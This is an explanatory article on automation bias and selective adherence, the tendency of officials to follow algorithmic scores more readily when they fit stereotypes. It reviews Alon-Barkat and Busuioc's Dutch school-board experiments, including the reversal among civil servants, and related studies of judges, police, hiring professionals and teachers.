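# Selective adherence: do officials follow algorithms more readily when the advice fits a stereotype?

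## The two biases and the experiment built to tell them apart

Selective adherence is the tendency of decision-makers to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person they are judging. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) proposed it as a risk of government algorithms and tested it in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. They also tested for automation bias, an older and better-known worry that people defer too much to automated systems.

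Both biases concern decision-support algorithms, which give a score or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Judges in some American courts see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Police forces use crime predictions to plan patrols, and welfare agencies use scores to identify possible fraud or child neglect. These systems appeal partly because people hope a calculation will be more consistent and less prejudiced than an official. But a model that learns from past records can reproduce the discrimination in them, and it can't use facts missing from its data.

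The official is supposed to make up for this. A caseworker can read the whole file, talk to the applicant and override a score that makes no sense, and for some decisions the law requires a person to be involved. This safeguard works only if caseworkers override the bad scores. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people may "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack the time, context or skills to do better. Some may also follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility.

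### Automation bias

Research on automation bias began with cockpits and control rooms, long before current AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it or despite evidence against it.

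In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment that shows both. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights, in which they tracked a target, watched a map and monitored gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's team told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students obeyed it 3.92 times on average, and all but one obeyed it at least once.

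The same students still handled more events correctly overall than those who flew without the aid, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84. The trade-off was similar in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. Relying on a good system is usually sensible, so following its advice is biased only when other evidence should have changed the decision.

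One explanation for automation bias is that checking takes effort, and another is that people believe the machine knows better. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes earlier work in which overload and trust were the main drivers, and people were more likely to accept an output the harder it was to verify. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people never consult contrary evidence that is within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway.

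### Selective adherence and its neighbours

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc drew their second bias from two other literatures. Research on motivated reasoning finds that people, including officials, seek and accept information that fits their beliefs and find fault with information that doesn't. Research on bureaucratic discrimination finds that stereotypes about groups can affect civil servants' decisions without their noticing. Together, these findings imply that officials may accept or resist an algorithm's score, like any other information, depending on whom it concerns. American studies of risk scores in criminal justice had already suggested this.

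To see how these biases differ, suppose a welfare caseworker receives a high fraud score for an applicant whose bank statements are in order.

- **Automation bias:** the caseworker opens an investigation anyway, because the computer flagged the file.
- **Selective adherence:** the caseworker opens an investigation when the applicant has a foreign surname, and dismisses the same score when the applicant does not.
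- **Algorithm aversion:** the caseworker ignores the score, but would have acted on the same warning from a colleague.
- **Confirmation bias:** the caseworker took the applicant for a liar after one phone call, and now gives more weight to every document that supports this impression.

Selective adherence is a special case of confirmation bias, in which the prior belief is a stereotype about a group and the new information is advice. A selective official can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats as opposites, with the first causing too much compliance and the second too little. For example, an official might follow 90% of high-risk scores for one group and 50% for another group of the same size. A careful reviewer might have the same overall rate of 70%, so an audit that counted only how often officials override the system would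 find nothing wrong.

### Three hypotheses

From this material Alon-Barkat and Busuioc derived three predictions:

- **H1:** people follow an algorithm more than a human expert when the same contrary evidence stands against both.
- **H2:** people follow advice from either source more when it fits a stereotype.
- **H3:** the effect in H2 is stronger when the advice comes from an algorithm.

H1 predicts automation bias, and H2 predicts selective adherence. H3, if true, would make selective adherence a problem particular to algorithms, since H2 alone could also be true of advice from a consultant.

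The reasoning for H3 has two parts. The first is the "moral buffer", a term from Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), a paper mainly about military systems. Cummings argued that a computer interface can put psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions. Users come to feel that the automation is in charge, and so feel less responsible. If a sense of responsibility helps keep prejudice in check, an algorithm might weaken that restraint.

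The second part is that a number appears neutral. Most officials do not want to think of themselves as prejudiced, so one who doubts a teacher because of the teacher's surname has to suppress that thought or explain it away. On this account, a low score lets the official act on the doubt by providing a reason that doesn't refer to ethnicity. A human expert's opinion is a less convincing excuse, because people know that experts can be prejudiced too.

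Cummings reports one result that supports this case: when Skitka and two colleagues made people justify their performance in a flight simulation, the participants made fewer errors of both kinds. This links responsibility to automation bias, but it doesn't address prejudice. Much of the other evidence in the paper concerns distance from the victim, which doesn't increase when an algorithm replaces a consultant. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, for instance, 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, compared with 35% when the person was out of sight.

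A consultant's report can also serve as a buffer, because officials can say that the experts recommended the decision. Cummings herself notes that people feel less responsible when they work in groups. Some research on algorithm aversion even suggests that people feel more accountable when they use an algorithm, because it cannot share the blame if things go wrong. H3 is plausible, but there were good reasons to doubt it before the experiment.

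### The school-board task

A real dismissal in Washington, D.C., inspired the experiment. *When Value-Added Scores Don't Make Sense* (Loewus, 2012) summarises the case from reporting by Bill Turque of the Washington Post. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, had excellent ratings from classroom observers and praise from colleagues and parents. Her "value-added" score, a measure based on her students' test results, was low, and the district fired her. More than half of her students had come from a school then under investigation over an unusual number of erasures on its tests. If somebody had inflated the earlier results, the students would have seemed to do worse under Wysocki whatever she did. She appealed and lost. Jason Kamras, who had created the district's evaluation system, called such a wide gap between score and observations "quite rare" and stood by the result.

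The rules fixed how much the value-added score counted, so anyone using it had little room to choose whether to defer to it. According to Education Next (2022), value-added made up 50% of the evaluation for teachers of reading or math in grades 4 to 8, and classroom observations made up 35%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc kept the conflict between a score and a human assessment, but let participants decide how much weight to give each.

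Each participant plays a member of a Dutch school board that must drop one of three teachers. Participants see a written personnel evaluation of each teacher and an ILE score, a fictional prediction of the teacher's future performance on a scale from 1 to 10. The three teachers score 4, 6 and 8, and participants read that the prediction is 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never has the worst evaluation, so the two sources always conflict. Participants follow the advice if they drop the teacher who scored 4 and override it otherwise.

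The researchers then tell some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from consultants. In the second and third studies, they also vary whether the teacher with the lowest score has a Dutch or a Moroccan surname. People of Moroccan descent are a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority in the Netherlands, so a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan surname fits the stereotype.

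The experiment includes conflicting evidence to make the choice informative. If the teacher with the score of 4 also had the worst evaluation, nearly everyone would drop that teacher, and nobody could tell whether they had trusted the score, the evaluation or both. The evaluation is also easy to see, so the task is closer to the strong form of automation bias than to the weak one, although a participant who skims the text could still miss the conflict.

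The experiment needs the consultants as a comparison because the task has no correct answer. Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right, so following the aid when it contradicted them was a mistake. A personnel evaluation is one person's opinion of a colleague, and it may be reasonable to trust a prediction with 95% accuracy instead. If 70% of participants followed the algorithm, that figure alone could reflect either blind deference or good judgment. But if only 50% followed consultants who gave the same score with the same stated accuracy, the extra 20 points would have to come from the label "algorithm".

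People defer to machines partly because they assume machines are more accurate, and this control weakens that assumption because participants are told that the consultants are just as good. The task also involves much less multitasking than flying a plane, and workload is one of the main drivers of automation bias. The task is therefore a demanding test of H1 and could miss a bias that appears among busy officials who work with a trusted system every day.

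The test of H2 cannot distinguish selective adherence from ordinary discrimination, because the surname changes only for the teacher with the lowest score. A participant who would drop a teacher with a Moroccan surname whatever the score would count as following the advice, even though the advice made no difference. Separating the two would require a group that saw no scores, or a version in which a teacher with a higher score had the Moroccan surname.

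### Odds ratios and interactions

Research of this kind usually reports its findings as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who chose it divided by the number who did not. If 60 of 100 participants follow the advice, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. An odds ratio (OR) divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and 1 means no difference. It is easy to mistake an OR for a ratio of probabilities. If 60% of one group and 50% of another follow the advice, the OR is 1.5, but the first group is only 1.2 times as likely to follow it.

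H1 and H2 each compare two conditions, so a single odds ratio can test each one. H3 concerns whether the surname effect depends on the source of the advice, so testing it requires an interaction. The invented figures below assume 100 participants in each of four groups.

| Source of the score | Follow, Dutch surname | Follow, Moroccan surname | OR for the surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 50 (odds 1) | 60 (odds 1.5) | 1.5 |
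| Algorithm | 50 (odds 1) | 75 (odds 3) | 3 |

Both odds ratios are above 1, as H2 predicts. The interaction is the second divided by the first, 3/1.5 = 2, meaning that the algorithm doubles the surname effect, as H3 predicts. Had 60 participants followed the algorithm in the last group, both odds ratios would be 1.5 and the interaction would be 1: selective adherence, with no special role for the machine. A standard way to estimate all this at once is a logistic regression,

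log(odds of following) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂M + b₃(A × M),

where A is 1 for an algorithm and 0 for consultants, and M is 1 for a Moroccan surname and 0 for a Dutch one. Raising e to the power b₃ gives the interaction, so H3 predicts that b₃ is above zero.

Interactions are harder to estimate precisely than average effects. On the logarithmic scale that the regression uses, the margin of error in such a design is twice as wide for the interaction as for the average effect. In the invented example, the average surname effect across the two sources is an OR of about 2.1, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 1.4 to 3.2. This interval excludes 1, so the effect is statistically significant. The interval for the interaction runs from 0.9 to 4.5, which includes 1, even though the algorithm doubled the surname effect in these 400 people. A study can therefore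 give good evidence for H2 and still be too small to settle H3, and a non-significant interaction does not show that algorithms and human experts have the same effect.

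## What the three Dutch experiments found

Most participants overrode the advice, whoever gave it. About one in nine citizens and one in fifteen civil servants dropped the teacher with the lowest ILE score. If they had picked a teacher at random, one in three would have done so. Participants evidently gave the written evaluations far more weight than a prediction with a stated accuracy of 95%.

### No extra deference to the algorithm

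Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted that people would follow an algorithm more often than they would follow consultants who gave the same score (H1). They tested this in all three studies, the first two with citizens and the third with civil servants.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.15 |
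| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 |

Across the two citizen studies, participants followed the algorithm's advice about 0.6 percentage points more often than the consultants' advice. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 points less to 3.8 points more. This is consistent with a small automation bias in this task, but not with a large one.

Civil servants were less likely to follow the algorithm than the human consultants' advice. On the same assumption about group sizes, the interval for their odds ratio runs from about 0.34 to 0.84, entirely below 1. This is algorithm aversion, but the difference was fewer than four people in every hundred because few followed either source.

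These figures look very different from those in Skitka's flight simulator study, where students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. But her students were much busier, and the Dutch participants made only one decision about a tool they had never used, so they had no chance to get used to trusting it.

More recent evidence also suggests that effort matters. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work and when they had a favourable view of AI. In the school-board task, overriding the score took no extra work, because participants just chose a different teacher. The Dutch results are therefore compatible with automation bias in busy offices, but they are evidence against the idea that people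 defer to advice simply because it comes from an algorithm.

Even the 11% may overstate how many people the scores persuaded. If one participant in ten had clicked at random, a third of them would have chosen the teacher with the lowest score, accounting for more than three of the 11 percentage points. Others may have chosen that teacher because they disliked something in the evaluation. This matters for the second bias because participants who ignored the scores couldn't have followed them selectively.

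### The surname effect among citizens

H2 predicted that people would follow the advice more when it fitted a stereotype. In study 2 the researchers tested this on the 792 participants of Dutch descent, the group in which they expected to find the stereotype. Of these participants, 12.3% dropped the teacher with the lowest score when that teacher had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch surname.

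The probability was 43% higher (12.3% against 8.6%), a difference of 3.7 percentage points. The odds ratio is 1.50, but reading it as "50% more likely" would overstate the effect. With two groups of equal size, the counts are about 49 people against 34, so the paper's best-known result depends on a difference of about 15 decisions.

The result is statistically significant at the conventional .05 threshold in a one-sided test (p = .042) but not in a two-sided test (p = .083). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the surname made no difference. The one-sided test includes only gaps in the predicted direction, while the two-sided test includes gaps in either direction.

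A one-sided test is fair if the researchers committed to a direction beforehand. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had some basis for using one. In the first preprint of their work, *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021), they describe both citizen experiments as pre-registered, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. But anyone who chooses a one-sided test agrees to treat an effect in the other direction as no finding, which would be awkward for this paper because study 3 produced such an effect.

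The sample was also small for an effect of this size. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight preference for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher to more than double the odds of dropping that teacher. If the true gap is 3.7 points, a study with 792 participants has about a 40% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test. An 80% chance would require about 2,100 participants.

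The result was weaker among participants who passed the manipulation checks, questions that test whether people noticed the details the researchers varied. A smaller sample normally gives a less precise estimate, but a surname can only influence people who notice it, so the effect should be clearest in this group.

### Little sign of an effect for the algorithm alone

The results look different again when split by the source of the score.

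| Source of the score | Dropped, Dutch surname | Dropped, Moroccan surname | OR for the surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | 1.1 |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% | 2.2 |

H3 predicted a stronger surname effect with the algorithm. The estimated effect was weaker with the algorithm, and nearly all of the overall effect came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the score. Each of the four groups had about 200 people, so the one-percentage-point difference under the algorithm amounts to about two people.

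The test of the interaction gave p = .147, so the difference between the two sources could easily be chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc correctly report that they found no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice, but this does not show that citizens selectively followed the algorithm. The combined odds ratio of 1.50 averages a large effect and a very small one, and the interval for the algorithm alone runs from about 0.6 to 2.1. That range is too wide to show much about whether prejudice affects the use of algorithms.

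It would be just as wrong to conclude that the algorithm protected the Moroccan-Dutch teacher from prejudice, since that requires a real difference between the two sources of advice. The unusual figure in the table is the 6.2% for the teacher with a Dutch surname when the advice came from consultants, while the other three lie between 10.6% and 12.9%. That 6.2% is about 12 people, and if it is low by chance, most of the surname effect in study 2 would disappear.

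For H3, the interaction is about 0.5, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.3. The algorithm may still have modestly increased the effect of the surname, but a doubling would be surprising.

### The reversal among civil servants

In study 3 the researchers gave the task to civil servants, who are closer to the people the theory describes. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0% dropped the teacher with the lowest score when that teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.3% when the surname was Dutch. The odds ratio was 0.57, with a two-sided p of .020.

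The published paper's abstract reports this as no pattern of selective adherence, which is true but understates the result. The civil servants showed an effect in the opposite direction, and by the usual two-sided standard the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for the original effect among citizens.

The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for either result alone. The surname's odds ratio was about 2.6 times as high among citizens as among civil servants, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. In the two samples combined, about 8% dropped the lowest-scoring teacher whichever surname the teacher had. So the studies give fairly good evidence that these citizens and civil servants reacted differently to a Moroccan surname, but much weaker evidence of a general tendency in either direction.

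### The childcare benefits scandal

Shortly before study 3, the Netherlands had been through a political crisis over almost the same problem that the experiment examined. The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a risk model to score applications, and officials examined those with high scores by hand. One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. It often made parents repay the whole benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros, over a small paperwork mistake. Many families fell into severe debt, and families with a migration background were hit especially hard. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, weeks before the fieldwork for study 3.

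Alon-Barkat and Busuioc regard the scandal as an illustration of their theory. It shows that manual checks can fail badly as a safeguard, since officials looked at the flagged files and the harm still happened. It is harder to say whether they followed the scores selectively. The model already treated applicants differently by nationality, so an official who trusted every score equally would have passed the discrimination on. The harsh recovery rules then did much of the damage. A test for selective adherence would have to compare files with the same risk score and check whether officials cleared applicants with Dutch names more often than the others.

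### Why the civil servants may have differed

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations for the reversal, and favour the one based on the scandal.

The first possible explanation is professional training. Civil servants learn to treat people equally and to give reasons for their decisions, which might make them less likely than the general public to act on a stereotype. This could explain why the effect disappeared, but it is less clear why the effect would reverse, since equal treatment would have produced equal percentages. The explanation also fits poorly with the research on bureaucratic discrimination that the hypothesis came from, because the officials in that research had professional training too.

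Alternatively, the civil servants may have given the answers they thought they should give. The surname was easy to notice, and an official asked to dismiss one of three teachers may have guessed what the researchers were studying. Someone who wants to avoid looking prejudiced may overcorrect, which would account for the reversal. If so, the result is weak evidence of how the same officials behave outside a study.

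The third explanation is that civil servants had learned from the scandal to be wary of algorithms and alert to discrimination. This would explain both unusual results of study 3. The officials were less willing to drop the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, and they trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. Training in equal treatment does not obviously explain the second result.

But the scandal would also have taught officials which answers were acceptable, so this explanation is hard to separate from the second. Officials would have spared the Moroccan-Dutch teacher whether they had become fairer or just more careful in surveys. There is also no earlier measurement of civil servants to compare with. If they would have answered the same way a few years before, the scandal does not explain their answers.

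Study 3 differed from the earlier studies in more than the participants' occupation. It took place later, with a separately recruited sample, and civil servants differ from the general public in education and other ways. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result. A better test would put citizens and civil servants through the same experiment in the same weeks, and repeat it once the scandal had faded from the news or in a country that never had one. Until someone does that, the scandal is a plausible explanation that the researchers arrived at after seeing the result.

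### Following advice or plain discrimination

All of this assumes that the surname changed how people used the advice, but the design can't separate that from ordinary discrimination. The table below shows two ways the figures for citizens in study 2 could have come about. No group judged the files without scores, so the percentages for such a group are invented.

| Account | Surname | Would drop without scores | Added by the score | Total |
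|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain discrimination | Dutch | 5.0% | 3.6 points | 8.6% |
| Plain discrimination | Moroccan | 8.7% | 3.6 points | 12.3% |
| Selective adherence | Dutch | 5.0% | 3.6 points | 8.6% |
| Selective adherence | Moroccan | 5.0% | 7.3 points | 12.3% |

The first account is that some participants are more willing to dismiss a teacher with a Moroccan surname, and the score affects both teachers equally. The second is that participants have no such preference until a low score gives them a reason, and then the score counts twice as much against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Both accounts predict the same totals, and the experiment measured only the totals.

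Study 3 has the same problem. Civil servants may have discounted a low score when it concerned a Moroccan-Dutch teacher, which would be selective adherence in reverse. Or they may have been reluctant to dismiss that teacher whatever the score, which would have nothing to do with the advice.

If the advice makes prejudice worse, an agency could reduce discrimination by withdrawing the scores or changing how officials see them. If officials were already prejudiced, withdrawing the scores would not change that. The comparison with consultants can't distinguish between these two accounts because both groups received a score. Adding a third group with no scores would help, but so few people followed the advice that the study would need several thousand participants.

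### How the third study went missing

People remember the finding as a simple one partly because of the order in which the results appeared. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc posted *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* on 3 March 2021 with only the two citizen studies, which had 1,509 participants. They concluded in the abstract that "selective, biased adherence" contradicts the promise of neutrality that had made algorithms attractive to governments. Given the evidence they had reported by then, the main doubts were how large the effect was and whether it extended to officials.

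They revised the preprint in January and June 2022. The journal article, which appeared online in 2022 and in print in 2023, includes the civil servants and discusses the reversal at length. Some later summaries leave out the reversal. VU Amsterdam's *How is AI affecting public sector decision makers?*, a page about Busuioc's research from her own university, mentions three experiments and reports that decision-makers deferred more to algorithms when predictions matched stereotypes, but doesn't mention that the civil servants did the opposite. An entry for *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* in an online reading list also leaves this out, though it gives the size of the third sample and has the tag "civil servants".

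Both summaries also link the effect to algorithmic advice, but citizens' figures barely differed by surname when the advice came from an algorithm. It would be more accurate to say that a Moroccan surname made Dutch citizens somewhat more likely to drop a low-scoring teacher, mainly when the score came from consultants, and made Dutch civil servants less likely to do so.

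## Evidence from judges, police officers and other professionals

The idea of selective adherence came partly from research on American courts. If judges override low scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, their decisions will be biased even if the scores are not. Several later studies have examined how professionals use algorithmic advice, but few test whether stereotypes affect that use.

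### Risk scores in American courts

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studies Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Regions of the state were already changing in different ways, and once Stevenson accounted for this, she found that the scores had no effect on racial disparities in detention. People sometimes cite the study as evidence that judges overrode low scores more often for Black defendants, but this is a stronger claim than Stevenson made. A statewide gap can arise even if every judge treats both races alike. For example, if judges in mostly white counties follow low scores and judges in mixed counties ignore them, more white defendants will go free.

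Ben Green and Yiling Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) comes closer to a test of selective adherence. They asked lay people to predict defendants' risk and showed only some of them an algorithm's score. *Man and Machine* (2026), Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that people who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, though less accurately than the algorithm. They also made fewer false positive errors (wrongly predicting that someone would offend) for both Black and white defendants. But when defendants were high-risk, the score led people to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white ones, an effect Green and Chen call "disparate interactions".

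Green and Chen's experiment had a control group that saw no score, which the Dutch school-board experiment lacked. This matters because ordinary discrimination would have produced the same racial gap with or without a score, whereas they found that the score changed the gap. However, their participants were not judges, and their predictions did not affect whether anyone went to jail.

The review's most relevant result on real judges comes from Virginia, where an algorithm recommends some low-risk offenders for alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the recommendation. The departures meant longer sentences for Black offenders, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient sentences. Selective adherence would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency to sentence Black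 offenders more harshly whatever the algorithm recommended.

Other evidence in the review seems to count against selective adherence. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on risk assessment and found little evidence of disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but also few high-quality studies. In the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment score, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score agreed with it 70% of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it, and this held across race and gender.

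However, these results show only whether a score has a disparate impact, meaning that it changes the racial gap in outcomes. Judges can follow a score selectively without changing that gap. Suppose that judges without a score jail 30% of white and 40% of Black defendants whose risk is equally low. They then receive a score that recommends release for all of these defendants, and they ignore it. The gap is still ten percentage points, so the score has had no disparate impact. Yet in an audit, the judges would appear to have followed the score for 70% of white defendants and only 60% of Black ones.

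The same example shows why an agreement rate of 70% is weak evidence of influence, since judges would have released many of those defendants anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They see no sign of over-reliance, and in Virginia the algorithm's influence shrank over time.

Judges also override scores for reasons unrelated to race. An override can reflect useful information or a poor hunch. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm would have. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

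### Police officers and professional intuition

*'Just like I thought'*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, concerns a belief that officers acquire through their work. In the study, 124 Dutch police officers each received up to three scenarios, 294 in total. The officer had to choose between two places to intercept the offenders after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

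The researchers interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would favour. Cash-machine robbers usually escape in fast cars by the highway, for example, so the place near the highway entrance fitted the officers' professional judgment and the other did not. The system randomly recommended one place to some officers and the other place to others. It also gave some of them a reason, such as that robbers often flee by the highway.

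Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| Recommendation | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice about 0.4 points more when it fitted their judgment (p = .003). Explanations made no significant difference (p = .328). They may have helped slightly when the advice was unexpected, but this interaction was not significant either (p = .42).

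Selten and colleagues conclude that officers "trust and follow" advice that confirms their judgment. The evidence for trust is much stronger than the evidence for following, because the researchers do not report how often officers followed each kind of advice, only that officers with more trust were more likely to follow it (p = .045). Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following by about 1.3, so a difference of 0.4 points would raise the rate of following by only about two percentage points. The fit with professional judgment may also have affected choices directly rather than through trust, but the published figures are not enough to estimate that effect.

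Their regression implies that officers agreed with the system about 58% of the time overall. Slightly more than half of the system's recommendations went against officers' training, so officers who ignored it and usually went where their training suggested would have agreed with it about half the time or less. The advice therefore probably changed some decisions. The researchers also had a group of officers who received no advice, but left it out of the analysis because none of their hypotheses needed it. That group could show how often officers chose each place without advice, and therefore how much the advice changed their choices.

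This is confirmation bias, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. An officer who knows how robbers usually escape has good reason to doubt a system that sends the police elsewhere, and the scenarios had no correct answer to show who was right. They also didn't include a suspect's name or ethnicity, so the experiment can't show whether officers would treat advice about people the same way.

The officers in the experiment took part in May and June 2021, only months after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, yet they gave even unwelcome advice an average trust score near 5 out of 7. If the scandal made Dutch officials wary of algorithms, that wariness may not have extended to systems that predict escape routes.

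### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment with professionals. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if they picked someone who had done many sums or repaid a large amount. A third of the professionals decided without AI grades. Another third received grades from an AI system trained on all six characteristics, which favoured men and Germans, and the rest received grades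 from a "fair" version that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told both of these groups which kind of system they had.

That information made no difference. Participants followed the fair and the discriminatory system equally often and rated them as equally fair. They didn't follow either system much. Even when a system strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This cost them money. Bankers with the discriminatory system received an average repayment of 110 points, but would have received 120 by always taking its advice.

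It is unclear whether this is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because nobody received the same advice from a human expert. It is certainly not strong automation bias, but the discriminatory system still did some harm, since participants who used it chose Italians less often.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's news summary of the experiment, reports that the fair system reduced gender bias but does not mention that this bias had favoured women. Professionals who decided alone chose women more often than equally qualified men, and the fair system reduced this advantage. The system did not reduce German participants' bias against Italian applicants.

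### How preferences can matter equally with and without AI

Before making any choices, participants stated which kinds of applicant they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them. Gaudeul and colleagues found that these preferences affected choices even when the fair system gave advice. They also found that preferences had no consistently larger or smaller effect with AI than without it. The two findings are compatible because they describe different parts of the same relationship. In simplified form,

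chance of choosing the woman = a + b × preference for women.

Here *a* is how often someone with no gender preference chooses the woman, and *b* is how much each point of preference adds. An AI system can change *a* without changing *b*, as in these invented figures.

| | Prefers men (−1) | No preference (0) | Prefers women (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Fair AI | 46% | 51% | 56% |

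The fair system reduces the overall bias by bringing the average close to an even split. But people who prefer women still choose women ten percentage points more often than people who prefer men do. Preferences matter as much as before because the system shifts everyone's choices by the same amount.

One reason the researchers compared *b* across the groups is that a fair and accurate system can, in theory, make discrimination worse by removing lucky mistakes. Suppose an employer will hire a woman only if her score is at least two points higher than a man's, and the real scores are 7 for the woman and 6 for the man. With accurate advice, the employer sees a gap of one point and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. If accurate advice often removed such mistakes, *b* would be larger with AI, but the experiment gave no clear sign that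 it was.

The comparison also tests selective adherence. If people follow advice mainly when it matches their preferences, someone who prefers men will accept the system's grades when they favour the man and ignore them otherwise, and someone who prefers women will do the opposite. Advice would then drive their choices further apart, and *b* would rise. But *b* did not rise, which fits the "plain discrimination" account of the Dutch results better: people brought their preferences to the task, and the advice did not add to them.

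This evidence is useful because the experiment included a group without advice. An important limitation is that participants barely followed the system, so *b* would not have risen much even if all of their adherence had been selective. They also reported their preferences openly before they started, whereas the theory of selective adherence includes stereotypes that people would not admit to.

The discriminatory system's preference for men had more effect on male participants, as one would expect if people selectively follow advice that favours their own group. The report is inconsistent about nationality. In one passage the system's preference for Germans has a larger effect on Italian participants, and in another on German participants.

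### Teachers who thought they were checking an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people defer to a machine more than to a person. They asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check the grade on one student's exercise, which had five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the 5 was too harsh and should have been an 8. The others saw only one, so the 5 was too lenient and should have been a 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and half that an algorithm had.

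The researchers then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the right one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be wrong by three points.

| Grade to check | Average error, colleague | Average error, algorithm | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (p = .003) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (p = .685) |

When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. The researchers describe the error left after correction as 22% larger in that group, based on the adjusted difference of 0.30 points. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Teachers in both groups still corrected roughly half of the error or more.

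This result supports automation bias, at least for harsh advice, and the test was fairly strict because the correct grade was easy to work out. The result differs from the Dutch experiments, where people did not defer to the algorithm more than to consultants even though its advice was to dismiss someone. One possible reason is that a grade looks like something a computer can calculate, while a dismissal requires judgment. The stakes were also lower, since an imaginary student would lose a few points if a teacher left a bad grade alone.

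Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh grade makes an algorithm seem more competent, but their evidence for this is less convincing than for their main result. Teachers rated competence after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice. The paper also reports both that teachers rated the human grader as more able in each scenario and that the AI label raised perceived ability when the grade was harsh.

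The experiment does not test selective adherence, because the researchers did not vary the student's ethnicity or gender. They could easily adapt it by showing one group of teachers the harsh grade under a Greek name, a second group the same grade under an Albanian name, and a third group no grade. The results would show whether teachers accept a bad grade more readily when it fits a stereotype.

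### How the evidence divides

The studies differ in what they tested, and most of them do not bear directly on stereotypes.

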